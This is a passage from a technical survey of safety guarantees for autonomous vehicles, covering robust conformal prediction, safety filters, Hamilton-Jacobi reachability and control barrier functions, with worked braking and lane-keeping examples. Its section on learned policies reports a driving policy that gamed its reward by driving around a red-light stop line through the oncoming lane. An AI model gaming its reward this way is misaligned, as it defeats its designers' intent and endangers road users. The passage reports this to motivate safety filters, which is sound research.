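This is good evidence that the correction matters, but the test used a predictor that did not account for reactions, which made the problem unusually severe. The solution was also easier than usual because the researchers had written the pedestrian's behaviour themselves. On a real street, they would need about a thousand comparable encounters with the same plan before each update, and the car could not replan during an encounter.

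### Why lost coverage need not mean a collision

A second test used six simulated quadcopters, one of them controlled by the planner. The corrected margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 metre by the fifth, while coverage stayed above 90 per cent. No method had a collision, with or without the correction.

This result does not show that the correction is unnecessary. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar neighbours, so a change in the planner's behaviour affected them little. The uncorrected method did not lose coverage as it had with the pedestrian, so the test cannot show whether such a loss would have been harmless. The researchers also used κ = 0.6. Their safety proof allows any value below 1, but their proof that the margin converges requires κ below one third, so the theory did not guarantee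 the convergence they observed.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) provides better evidence. In simulations with three vehicles, a method that calibrated only once missed the true position in 40.4 per cent of predictions, four times the permitted rate, but the collision rate was only 2.33 per cent.

Coverage is sufficient for safety when the planner respects the prediction region, but it is not necessary, because a vehicle can leave the region without causing a collision. It can leave on the side facing away from the ego vehicle or when the ego vehicle is far away, or the two vehicles can still avoid each other.

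These reasons offer little reassurance against an adversary. The prediction error in the simulation was harmless because the pedestrian stepped away from the car. An attacker would look for an error that hides a movement towards the ego vehicle when the vehicle has the least room. The ratio of misses to collisions in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to the ratio under attack.

### Waiting for the shift to settle, or measuring it

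Binny and Dixit also deal with reactions to the ego vehicle, but they let behaviour shift and recalibrate until it stops shifting. After each round, they move the margin most of the way to its newly computed value. If each change in behaviour is smaller than the change in margin that caused it, the margin settles at a value that is correct for the behaviour it produces.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes from outside the ego vehicle, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. The ego vehicle measures a quantity describing current conditions, and a generative model produces artificial prediction errors to match. The planner calibrates on these errors and adds a correction for the difference between artificial and real ones. The paper leaves shifts caused by the ego vehicle to future work.

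| Method | Main assumption | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A safe first margin, and known limits on how strongly plans and people react | In every episode, if a plan exists |
| Binny and Dixit | Each round of reactions is smaller than the last | Only after the margin has settled |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Conditions are measurable, and the error of the artificial data has a known limit | Throughout a drive, if a plan exists at every step |

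Binny and Dixit give the weakest guarantee. Their process starts without any margin, and in the two-vehicle simulation 42.5 per cent of those first runs ended in a collision, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. After four rounds the collision rate was 0.5 per cent, and vehicles fell outside their regions in 12.35 per cent of predictions, within the 15 per cent target.

With three vehicles, the same method had a miss rate of 11.03 per cent, above the 10 per cent target. When the researchers ran it for longer, the margins began to change again, which they take as a sign that the point where they had settled was unstable. The assumption behind the guarantee therefore seems to have failed in their own test. A version that also retrained the predictor in each round had a miss rate of 7.1 per cent and no collisions.

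Rahaman and colleagues tested ten simulated environments that differed increasingly from the original one, and trained their generative model on only five of them. With the correction, coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target and the car was almost always safe in all ten. Without it, the car had collisions when it followed its first plan to the end. Replanning prevented many of these collisions even where coverage got worse, which again shows that safety does not always fall with coverage.

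An adversary could exploit the way this method measures conditions. In the simulation, the car estimated them from how fast other vehicles moved sideways during a short initial period. The hatchback's driver could hold a steady line until the planner had calibrated for calm traffic, then swerve. The correction covers this only if its assumed limit is large enough to include such a driver.

### Harm that the guarantee does not cover

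An attack can also cause harm while the guarantee still holds. Suppose a false forecast puts the hatchback in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner has enlarged the region to q + M. The region still contains the hatchback's true path, so coverage holds. But the region also blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle has to brake for a car that isn't in its lane.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes at 8 m/s². A car 10 metres behind it, at the same speed, starts to brake equally hard one second later. The car behind hits the ego vehicle 1.75 seconds after the ego vehicle began braking, at a relative speed of 8 metres per second (29 km/h). A guarantee against hitting the hatchback remains true. A guarantee about fault may also remain true, since the car behind was following too closely.

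The designer could count the car behind as another road user that the plan must avoid. But that would rule out hard braking too, and may leave the planner with no admissible plan. The robust theorems, like the earlier conformal ones, apply only when a plan exists, so an attacker who makes the planning problem unsolvable removes the guarantee even if the region has perfect coverage. Tests in ordinary traffic don't show how often this would happen under attack, because an attacker can deliberately try to cause it.

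Regions that are too wide can also stop the car. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle simulation, the method that calibrated only once had no collisions and missed just 0.3 per cent of predictions. But in 9.5 per cent of its runs, the ego vehicle failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds, sometimes because of a deadlock. It was still the safest method they tested by the theorem's measure, which excludes accidents that a car can cause by stopping in a live lane.

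Designers can include some of this harm in the guarantee by adding emergency braking and stopping in traffic to the list of bad events. The guarantee then gives a more accurate picture of safety, but it is harder to prove because the enlarged region that prevents collisions also causes the braking.

### Does this only exchange one assumption for another?

A sceptic could say that robust methods gain nothing over ordinary conformal prediction, because an attacker can violate the assumptions of both. The ordinary method assumes exchangeability, and the robust versions assume known sensitivity constants and a known perturbation budget, which an attacker can exceed.

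Even so, the new assumptions are often easier to check. A developer can't test whether a future attacker will resemble past traffic, but can bound the predictor's sensitivity before the car goes on the road, because the predictor is fixed software. The budget also has a physical meaning, such as the room a car has within its lane.

The robust guarantee also fails more gradually. If the driver exceeds a budget of 0.2 metres by 0.05 metres and the sensitivity is 9, the region is at most 0.45 metres too small. It loses coverage only on trips where the ordinary error was already within 0.45 metres of q.

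A developer does not have to choose one budget. Massena and colleagues leave the ordinary region unchanged and calculate how far its coverage could fall under attack, with bounds that hold for all budgets at once. They also found that the proof of an earlier published guarantee of this kind had overlooked a form of overfitting, which they avoid by using a separate set of data. Their method is for image classifiers, but a table of similar bounds for a trajectory predictor would let a regulator see what protection remains if the attacker is stronger than expected.

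The reply is weaker when the constants describe people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues admit that their theoretical limit on a pedestrian's reaction grows so quickly with the planning horizon that it can be far too cautious. They suggest estimating it from observed reactions instead, which sacrifices some confidence in the result. The method also assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a proportionately small change in the pedestrian's path. But someone at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can affect which they do. At a normal walking pace, the two choices are about 4 metres apart after three seconds. A constant large enough to cover that jump would usually make the region too wide to drive around.

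An intruder who can write any forecast into the planner is not limited by a perturbation budget. The only remaining limit on where the road user could be is how far it can physically move. The region that covers all of those positions is the reachable set, which does not depend on the forecast.

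## Bounded-disturbance guarantees in safe reinforcement learning

Worst-case guarantees can also cover disturbances to the ego vehicle's motion, as in the earlier lane-keeping example. Researchers have developed many of these guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect more reward.

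### Why a learned policy needs a filter

A policy learns to maximise the reward its designers wrote, which may differ from what they wanted. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, where every moving car used the same policy. The reward included a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. But the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in a different simulator. Most of the rest arose because the two simulators define a violation differently.

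The researchers also observed 117 stop-sign violations. They had set no penalty for running a stop sign, and in 14 per cent of these cases the policy drove on and created a dangerous situation.

An earlier system, Gigaflow, did much better, driving more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. But a low failure rate in a simulator does not prove safety, and it is weak evidence about situations the simulator leaves out. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that training on a real road would also be dangerous, because new policies act at random and crash often.

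A safety filter can protect the vehicle both during and after training. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the filter's two tasks as monitoring and intervention. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes or replaces any that could lead to a failure, usually using a fallback policy designed only for safety. Pek and Althoff's safety layer works this way.

As with that layer, the proof holds whatever the policy proposes, provided the filter itself and its measurements are intact.

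### The largest safe set

The proof starts from a model of the vehicle:

x′ = f(x, u, d), with d in D

Here x is the current state, such as position and speed, u is the control, d is the disturbance, D is the disturbance set, x′ is the next state, and f is a known function. Hsu and colleagues point out that any recorded history fits some choice of f and D, since d could be the next state itself. The model is therefore informative only if D is small.

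The designer also lists the failure states, such as a collision. A car heading for a wall 5 metres away at 20 metres per second has not failed yet but can no longer stop, so avoiding failure one step at a time is not enough. A safe set contains no failure states, and some policy can keep the vehicle inside it forever, whatever disturbances from D occur. The largest safe set contains every state from which a policy can avoid failure forever under any such disturbances. In the lane-keeping example, it is the full permitted width when the disturbance is at most 0.1 metres per step, and empty when the disturbance can reach 0.3 metres.

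Small safe sets are easy to find but not very useful. For example, a car that stays parked is in one. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge. With the largest safe set, the filter has to override only actions that could take the vehicle out of the set at the next step, so the policy can still achieve the best performance that safety allows.

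### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by treating safety as a game. The controller chooses u to keep the vehicle away from failure, and an imaginary opponent chooses d to push it there. Let g(x) be the present margin, for example the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in a failure state. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play perfectly:

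V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The value V is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can secure from the next state. The opponent chooses after seeing u, which gives it an advantage and makes the result more cautious. The largest safe set is the set of all states where V is at least zero.

To compute V, a program lays a grid over the possible states, sets V equal to g everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The filter then computes the lowest value that could follow the policy's proposed action. If that value is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces it with the action whose lowest possible value is highest. The filter intervenes only at the boundary of the safe set.

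The grid is the main obstacle, because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a drone model with ten variables needs about 10¹⁷ grid points, at 50 points per variable. The ego vehicle and one other car need five variables if the model uses relative positions and headings. A third car raises the number to nine, so a grid is impractical for even three cars.

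### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s², but an unmodelled downhill slope of up to about 10 per cent can reduce its deceleration by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, it slows at 5 m/s² and needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At this speed, the boundary of the safe set is therefore 40 metres from the obstacle.

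For a gap of s metres and a speed of v metres per second, the value is V = s − v²/10. At 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap, V is 10, so the car can stop at least 10 metres short of the obstacle on any permitted slope. With a 39-metre gap at the same speed, V is −1, and no policy can guarantee a stop in time.

If the learned policy never brakes, the filter does nothing until the gap is 40 metres and then brakes fully. On the worst slope, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. On a level road it stops after 33.3 metres, with 6.7 metres to spare.

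A real filter acts at intervals, so it must account for how the car could move before its next action. In 0.1 seconds without braking, the car covers 2 metres and the slope can add 0.1 metres per second to its speed. The filter must therefore start braking once the gap is below 42.4 metres.

### Robust control barrier functions

A filter that waits for the boundary can make the ride very rough. The car in the example goes from no braking to full braking at once, and a policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary makes the filter switch on and off repeatedly. A control barrier function allows a smoother correction. It is a function h that is non-negative on a safe set and that the controller prevents from falling too fast. The robust version requires this under the worst disturbance in D:

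max over u of min over d of ḣ(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far inside the set but not to fall at all at the boundary. If the inequality holds everywhere in the set, an acceptable action always exists, and a vehicle that always takes one never leaves the set.

The filter chooses the acceptable action closest to the policy's own:

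minimise (u − u_policy)², provided that min over d of ḣ(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

In the stopping example, h can be the value itself, s − v²/10, with α(h) = h and time in seconds. The gap shrinks at rate v, and braking at u on a slope worth d reduces the speed at rate u − d. This gives ḣ = −v + v(u − d)/5. With the worst slope, d = 1, the condition becomes u ≥ 6 − 5h/v. At 20 metres per second, the filter therefore requires the following braking:

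| Gap to obstacle | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 m | 24 | 0 m/s² |
| 52 m | 12 | 3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |

When the gap is 52 metres, the filter raises the policy's braking from 1 m/s² to 3 m/s², but would leave braking of 4 m/s² unchanged.

Even with several controls, the calculation is fast enough to run while driving if the controls enter the equations of motion linearly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) describes the disturbance set by its corner points. The worst disturbance is then always at a corner, so the filter has to check only those points.

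The filter can also affect training, because a learning program that does not account for the filter's correction attributes the result to the action it proposed. Emam and colleagues include the correction in the training calculation, so that the policy learns from the action the vehicle took.

Finding a valid h is much harder than using one. If a designer chose h = s − v²/20 in the stopping example, the filter would require braking of 11 m/s² at the boundary of the resulting set, which is more than the car can achieve. When no action satisfies the condition, Emam and colleagues let their filter break it at a high penalty, so the vehicle always has a command to follow, but the guarantee no longer applies. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a better solution, the backup barrier function. It builds the safe set from states in which a fixed backup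 policy can recover, so under its assumptions an acceptable action always exists.

### Where the disturbance set comes from

The simplest source of a disturbance bound is an engineer's judgement. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) assumed that unmodelled forces could change a drone's vertical acceleration by at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They then started an untrained controller in mid-air. The drone fell until it reached the boundary of the safe set, where the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The controller could climb by itself after about 40 seconds and roughly followed its target path after 60, and the drone never hit the floor.

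This convincingly shows that the filter can work even with a poor policy. But it relies on the 1.5 m/s² disturbance limit being large enough, and a designer who is unsure will choose a larger one. In the stopping example, raising the limit from 1 to 2 m/s² moves the boundary from 40 to 50 metres, and raising it to 4 m/s² moves the boundary to 100 metres.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) uses a budget for the total disturbance over time instead of a maximum at each instant. Its filter keeps the vehicle in states where defeating the fallback policy would take at least the whole remaining budget. This suits strong but brief disturbances, such as gusts, though someone still has to choose the budget.

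The disturbance bound can also come from the vehicle's own measurements. The difference between the measured and predicted acceleration is a sample of the disturbance in that state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, uses these samples to estimate the disturbance's mean and standard deviation in every state. Fisac and colleagues set the bound to the range that should contain the disturbance with 95 per cent probability, while Herbert and colleagues used three standard deviations either side of the mean, or 99.7 per cent. If the slope in the stopping example reduced the braking deceleration by 0.4 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the three-standard-deviation range would have an upper limit of 0.7 m/s² and put the boundary at 37.7 metres.

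This method assumes that the disturbance depends smoothly and repeatably on the state, and that the chosen statistical model fits. These assumptions may hold for wind that varies with height, but they don't hold for an intruder who interferes with the brakes on one approach and not the next.

The 99.7 per cent also applies to each state separately, so about three in 1,000 states on the boundary would be expected to have disturbances outside their range. Fisac and colleagues ease this problem by proving that the range only has to be correct all along one surface of equal V between the vehicle and failure. The probability that it is correct there is hard to calculate, however, because their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

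Changing the disturbance set also requires computing a new safe set. Herbert and colleagues cut the average computation time for their ten-variable drone model to 3.3 minutes by splitting the model into three parts and starting from the previous solution. That is a large improvement, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 3 kilometres in that time. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) predicts the disturbance limits from recent measurements and computes safe sets while a drone is flying. This method responds faster, but it relies on recent patterns continuing.

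Designers can also learn the whole model of motion and use conformal prediction to limit its errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* applies this to seven tasks, including lane following. The researchers calibrate the errors on 1,000 trajectories. They then take N = 2,000 new starting states and check whether the predicted path, widened by the error margin, avoids failure. Their theorem gives:

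probability of safety ≥ (share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

With their settings of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.03. Even a policy that passes from every start therefore gets a guarantee of only 83 per cent, for a limited number of steps. This is far too low for a car, although stricter settings and more data would raise it.

The method needs no assumption about the form of the disturbance, but like the earlier conformal methods, it assumes that new trips come from the same distribution and that the policy stays the same. The theorem also requires the stated coverage for each starting state, while ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average. This matters little when nearly every starting state passes, because average coverage still supports a slightly lower bound, obtained by subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α.

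### Training an adversary to find the safe set

Neural networks can estimate the value function V for systems with far too many variables to compute it on a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists learned methods for systems with up to 112 variables, but none of the listed methods that work without a model of the system accounts for an adversarial disturbance.

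Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, do allow for one. They first prove that V is itself a robust control barrier function, and that its safe set is the largest possible. They then define Q(x, u, d) as the smaller of the present margin g(x) and the value of the next state. Their filter picks the action closest to the policy's that satisfies:

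min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β sets how much of the value V must remain after one step. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, at least 90 per cent must remain. The safest available action preserves all of V in the worst case, so at least one action always passes. Any action that passes leaves the next value non-negative, so the same argument applies at the next step. The filter needs only Q and V, not the equations of motion.

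The proof applies to the exact V and Q, which nobody can compute for a large system. Oh and colleagues therefore train three neural networks together. One estimates Q, another selects controls to raise it, and the third, the adversary, takes each control as input and selects a disturbance to lower it. The researchers then train the adversary further against many different controllers. While the system runs, the filter treats the adversary's disturbance as the worst case instead of searching the whole disturbance set.

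Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to these approximations. They prove that if the adversary is the best among all networks with nearly the same parameters, an action that passes against it also passes against those networks. A very different disturbance could still do more harm.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum with only two state variables, so they could compare the learned safe set with the true one computed on a grid. The learned set nearly filled the true set and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed barrier functions. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs that started near the edge of each filter's own safe set, against the worst disturbance the researchers could compute. The new method's advantage in this test was therefore that it allowed the pendulum more freedom.

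The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push the robot with up to 50 newtons. The new filter kept the robot from falling too low in all 50 trials. A filter that intervened only at the boundary succeeded in 38 per cent of trials, and the unfiltered policy in 16 per cent. Oh and colleagues attribute the boundary filter's poor result to errors in the learned value, which leave no room for recovery when the filter acts at the last moment.

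The comparison was biased towards the new filter, because the adversary in the trials was the same network the filter used to predict the worst case. Fifty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent, and neither experiment involved a car.

Oh and colleagues suggest recovering some guarantee for the learned filter by calibrating it with conformal prediction or simulating the worst case before each action. Calibration would replace the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends adversarial training to systems whose motion and disturbances are hard to specify. Any guarantee would then also depend on how well the learned model represents real disturbances.

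## When the disturbance model is wrong

In the stopping example, the filter starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle because its designer assumed that a slope could reduce the car's 6 m/s² of braking by at most 1 m/s². Suppose the car loses 2 m/s² instead, perhaps because the brakes are worn and the road is steep. From 20 metres per second, it now needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 8.9 metres per second (32 km/h), even though the filter worked as designed.

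Oh and colleagues treat the disturbance set as part of the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Outside those conditions the proof no longer applies, but the car won't necessarily crash. The outcome depends on the kind of error and on how much steering or braking the car has in reserve.

### How the model can be wrong

In the example above, the bound was too small. Too little data can cause this as easily as poor judgement. In one flight experiment, Fisac and colleagues let a drone replace its initial disturbance limit of 1.5 m/s² with a range learned from its first 10 seconds of flight. The range was too narrow, so the new safe set was too large. But the drone also checked its measurements against the range as it flew, which kept it away from the ground until it had 20 seconds of data and a better estimate.

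The model may also treat a deliberate disturbance as random. In *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) guarantee that a learning controller stays within its limits at every step with a chosen probability. They assume that the disturbance follows a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. As in the lane-keeping example, an intruder can break this assumption with pushes of ordinary size. Random pushes of about 0.05 metres partly cancel out, but ten pushes of that size to the left move the car half a metre if it does not correct for them. A steady crosswind that the designer left out of the mean would have the same effect.

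Some disturbances depend on what the ego vehicle does. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* includes a simulated car with a hidden fault that sometimes reverses its steering command. The harder the car steers away from an obstacle, the harder the fault can turn it towards the obstacle, but the fault has no effect when the car drives straight. Other drivers can also react to the ego vehicle. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) describes an autonomous car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke a driver to block it, and hesitation may prompt others to speed up and close the gap. A disturbance bound measured while the car kept to its own lane would not cover either reaction.

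The disturbance can also enter through a channel the model omits. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) distinguishes "matched" disturbances, which act through the same channel as the controls, from unmatched ones. In the stopping example, the modelled disturbance is matched because it acts only on the car's deceleration. If the obstacle is a lorry that rolls backwards at 1 metre per second, the gap closes faster than the model allows, even though the slope stays within its assumed limit. On the steepest permitted slope, a car that starts braking at 40 metres hits the lorry at a relative speed of √(21² − 2 × 5 × 40), or about 6.4 metres per second (23 km/h).

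Finally, a disturbance model that was once correct can become wrong as conditions change. In the previous section, a car estimated from its own measurements that it would lose at most 0.7 m/s² of braking, which put the boundary at 37.7 metres. If its brakes then heat up on a long descent, the loss rises to 1 m/s², and the car still uses the old boundary, it hits the obstacle at about 4.8 metres per second (17 km/h).

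### No harm, a limited violation or a crash

An error in the disturbance model can be harmless. In the lane-keeping example, the proof covers sideways pushes of up to 0.1 metres per step, and the car can steer back by up to 0.2 metres. If the pushes reach 0.15 metres, the disturbance set is misspecified, but a controller that steers back towards the centre as far as possible still keeps the car within 0.5 metres of the centre, because it can correct more than the pushes add. The stopping car would also be safe if its brakes could deliver 7 m/s² rather than the 6 m/s² its designer counted on, because after losing 2 m/s² it would still have the 5 m/s² that the proof needs.

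*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more general result for errors in the control input. Errors up to a certain size leave the original safe set intact. For larger errors, the proof guarantees only that the system stays inside an enlarged set.

A car can end up in the enlarged set even when it has enough steering to avoid this, because a safety filter usually corrects the policy as little as possible. Let h = 0.5 − |x| be the distance left before the car leaves its permitted range. Suppose the filter lets h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, and it calculates this using the modelled pushes of 0.1 metres. If the real pushes are larger, each step can cost up to ε more than the filter expects:

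next h ≥ (1 − γ)h − ε

If h has fallen to −ε/γ, the next h is at least −(1 − γ)ε/γ − ε, which equals −ε/γ. If h is above −ε/γ, the lower bound on the next h is higher too. So if a car starts inside the safe set, h never falls below −ε/γ.

With γ = 0.2 and real pushes of 0.2 metres, ε is 0.1 metres and the limit is −0.5 metres. If the car starts at the boundary and the policy keeps steering outwards, h can fall to −0.1, −0.18 and −0.244 metres in the first three steps, then more and more slowly towards −0.5. The further out the car is, the faster the filter makes it return. At −0.5 metres, the filter requires a return of 0.1 metres per step, which cancels the excess.

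This result holds only if the excess never exceeds ε and the filter has the car's true position. The filter must keep applying its rule outside the safe set, and the car must be able to steer as much as the rule requires. At h = −0.5 metres, the filter needs 0.1 metres of steering to cancel the modelled push and another 0.1 metres to bring the car back, which is all the steering the car has. The extra half metre must also be free of hazards. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a limit of the same form for controllers designed on a simplified, learned model, and likewise requires the whole enlarged set to be safe.

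A larger γ gives a tighter limit. With γ = 1, the car could go at most 0.1 metres past the boundary, but the filter would let it reach the boundary in a single step. A filter that acts earlier inside the safe set therefore brings the car back more slowly from outside it.

If the pushes reach 0.3 metres, they overpower the steering, as noted earlier, and nothing limits how far the car drifts. The formula gives a limit of −1 metre for ε = 0.2, but it no longer applies. The stopping car has the same problem, because the filter already requires full braking at the boundary. Its h = s − v²/10 falls from zero to −8 metres by the time of the crash. Without the obstacle, the car would stop 10 metres too late, so a 10-metre margin would have prevented the crash.

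### Input-to-state safety and a truck that braked late

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls a set input-to-state safe if the system always stays inside a slightly larger set, whose size grows with the disturbance. The designer can then assess how far an unexpectedly large disturbance could push the system outside the original set, instead of being left with no guarantee.

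Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, require this for disturbances of every finite size. Their theorem does not limit the control inputs, so for a real vehicle it holds only while the brakes can deliver the braking the controller commands.

Alan and colleagues tested the idea on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed a vehicle that braked hard from 16 metres per second. To repeat the test exactly, they streamed a recording of the leading vehicle's motion to the truck. Here h was the actual distance minus the required distance, so a negative value meant the truck was too close.

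The first controller used a standard control barrier function, with a proof that was valid for the simple model. The truck repeatedly came closer than the required distance because its brakes responded later than the model assumed. The difference between the commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s². This disturbance also depended on the controller's actions, since a delay matters most when the command changes quickly.

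Alan and colleagues then set the disturbance bound at 4.5 m/s² and made the controller brake earlier and harder. In the simplest version of their method, the guaranteed limit is

h ≥ −cδ² / (4α)

where δ is the disturbance bound, α sets how quickly h may shrink (like γ above), and a smaller tuning constant c makes the controller more cautious. A refined version becomes more cautious as the truck gets closer to the vehicle ahead. The table gives four of the nine settings they tried, with three runs each.

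| Controller setting | Guaranteed lowest h | Lowest h observed | Extra distance while cruising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, very cautious | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Simple, less cautious | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Refined, more cautious | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| Refined, less cautious | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

The truck results are good evidence that the approach works on a real vehicle. The truck kept the full required distance with five of the nine settings. With the other four, it fell short by 0.45 to 1.27 metres, well within the guaranteed limits. The required distance was never less than 2 metres, so the truck would still have stopped short of the vehicle ahead.

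The guarantees are much weaker than these results. Even the best one allowed the truck to come 3.8 metres closer than required. The required distance at a standstill is 2 metres, so none of the guarantees ruled out a collision. They also depend on the estimate of 4.5 m/s², which came from earlier runs of the same truck. Hotter brakes or a heavy trailer could make the difference larger than estimated.

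### Random noise and fixed forces

If noise is normally distributed, a single value falls outside the three-standard-deviation range from the previous section with probability 0.27 per cent. A controller that runs at 10 steps a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so noise that is independent from step to step leaves the range about 97 times an hour. The assumption behind a worst-case proof based on this range is therefore false about once every 37 seconds.

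Most of these excesses are small and brief, so the car may return to the safe set each time, as in the lane example. But a designer who wants a 99 per cent chance that the noise stays within its bound for the whole hour must set the bound at about 5.1 standard deviations, or about 5.6 for ten hours. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) describes this method, which treats unbounded noise as bounded with high probability. The bound grows only slowly with the number of steps, but the resulting reachable sets are much larger than those from a direct probabilistic analysis.

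Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded set, because a single large enough disturbance can push it out. They therefore calculate the probability that it leaves within a given number of steps.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) tightens such calculations. The method requires only limits on the variance of h and on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step, not the exact distribution. The controller must also keep the expected value of h from shrinking too fast. An intruder who always pushes in the same direction can break this condition even if no single push is unusually large.

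A fixed but unknown force, such as the pull of a misaligned wheel, is either inside the range for the whole hour or outside it at all 36,000 steps. If the three-standard-deviation range correctly describes the designer's uncertainty, the force is outside with probability 0.27 per cent. The expected number of excesses is still 97, but most cars have none and a few have 36,000. For those few, the disturbance never returns to the range, so the car has no chance to recover.

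### The drone and the fan

Fisac and colleagues tested what happens when a new force appears during operation. A small four-rotor drone flew slowly up and down while a reinforcement learning program improved its controller. The safety policy allowed for unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which was more than enough to cover the errors in the simple flight model.

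After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan. It stood on the ground and blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone, so the airflow was strongest near the ground. The flight model covered only vertical motion. The drone's other controllers had to use some of the available thrust to keep it level and in place, which changed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

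With the safety policy alone, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, and did so again when its planned path next led into the airflow. In another flight, the drone also checked its model online. At each moment, it used its latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance was inside the assumed set. If this probability fell below a threshold, the safety policy took over even when the drone was well inside the safe set. This time, the drone detected the discrepancy near the floor, retreated upwards and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

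The theory behind the check assumes that the disturbance varies smoothly from one state to another, so a disturbance that is inside the set by some margin cannot leave it immediately. As a rough example, if a car's loss of braking is 0.5 m/s² below the assumed limit and can rise by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of road, the model stays valid for at least 5 metres, or a quarter of a second at 20 metres per second.

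This theory does not cover the fan, because it treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the drone's state, and the researchers changed that function mid-flight. The retreat worked in the experiment, but the proof did not guarantee that it would. Fisac and colleagues describe the check as a "best-effort approach" in such conditions.

For cars, the most important lesson is that a robust safety policy can fail repeatedly in the same place if nothing compares its model with reality. The drone's retreat is harder to apply to cars, because the drone had calm air above it and enough thrust to get there. A car that discovers weak brakes 40 metres from an obstacle has no similar escape. In the stopping example, it would have to discover the problem at least 50 metres away, before the filter that waits for the boundary starts to brake. The smoother barrier-function filter starts braking at 64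 metres, which leaves 14 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to measure the loss of braking and respond.

A car can still adapt for the rest of its journey. If it detects a 2 m/s² loss of braking, it can slow from 20 to 17.9 m/s so that it can again stop within 40 m.

The truck experiment is the closest equivalent on a road vehicle. In both cases, a controller with a valid proof failed because of a force outside its model, and a modified controller avoided the failure. But Alan and colleagues measured the disturbance between runs and redesigned the controller themselves. The truck did not detect the error while driving, so the experiment supports designing for a larger disturbance rather than checking the model online.

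### What each remedy still assumes

Researchers have proposed several ways to relax the assumption that the disturbance bound is fixed and correct. Each replaces it with another assumption, which a different event can violate.

| Remedy | Remaining assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
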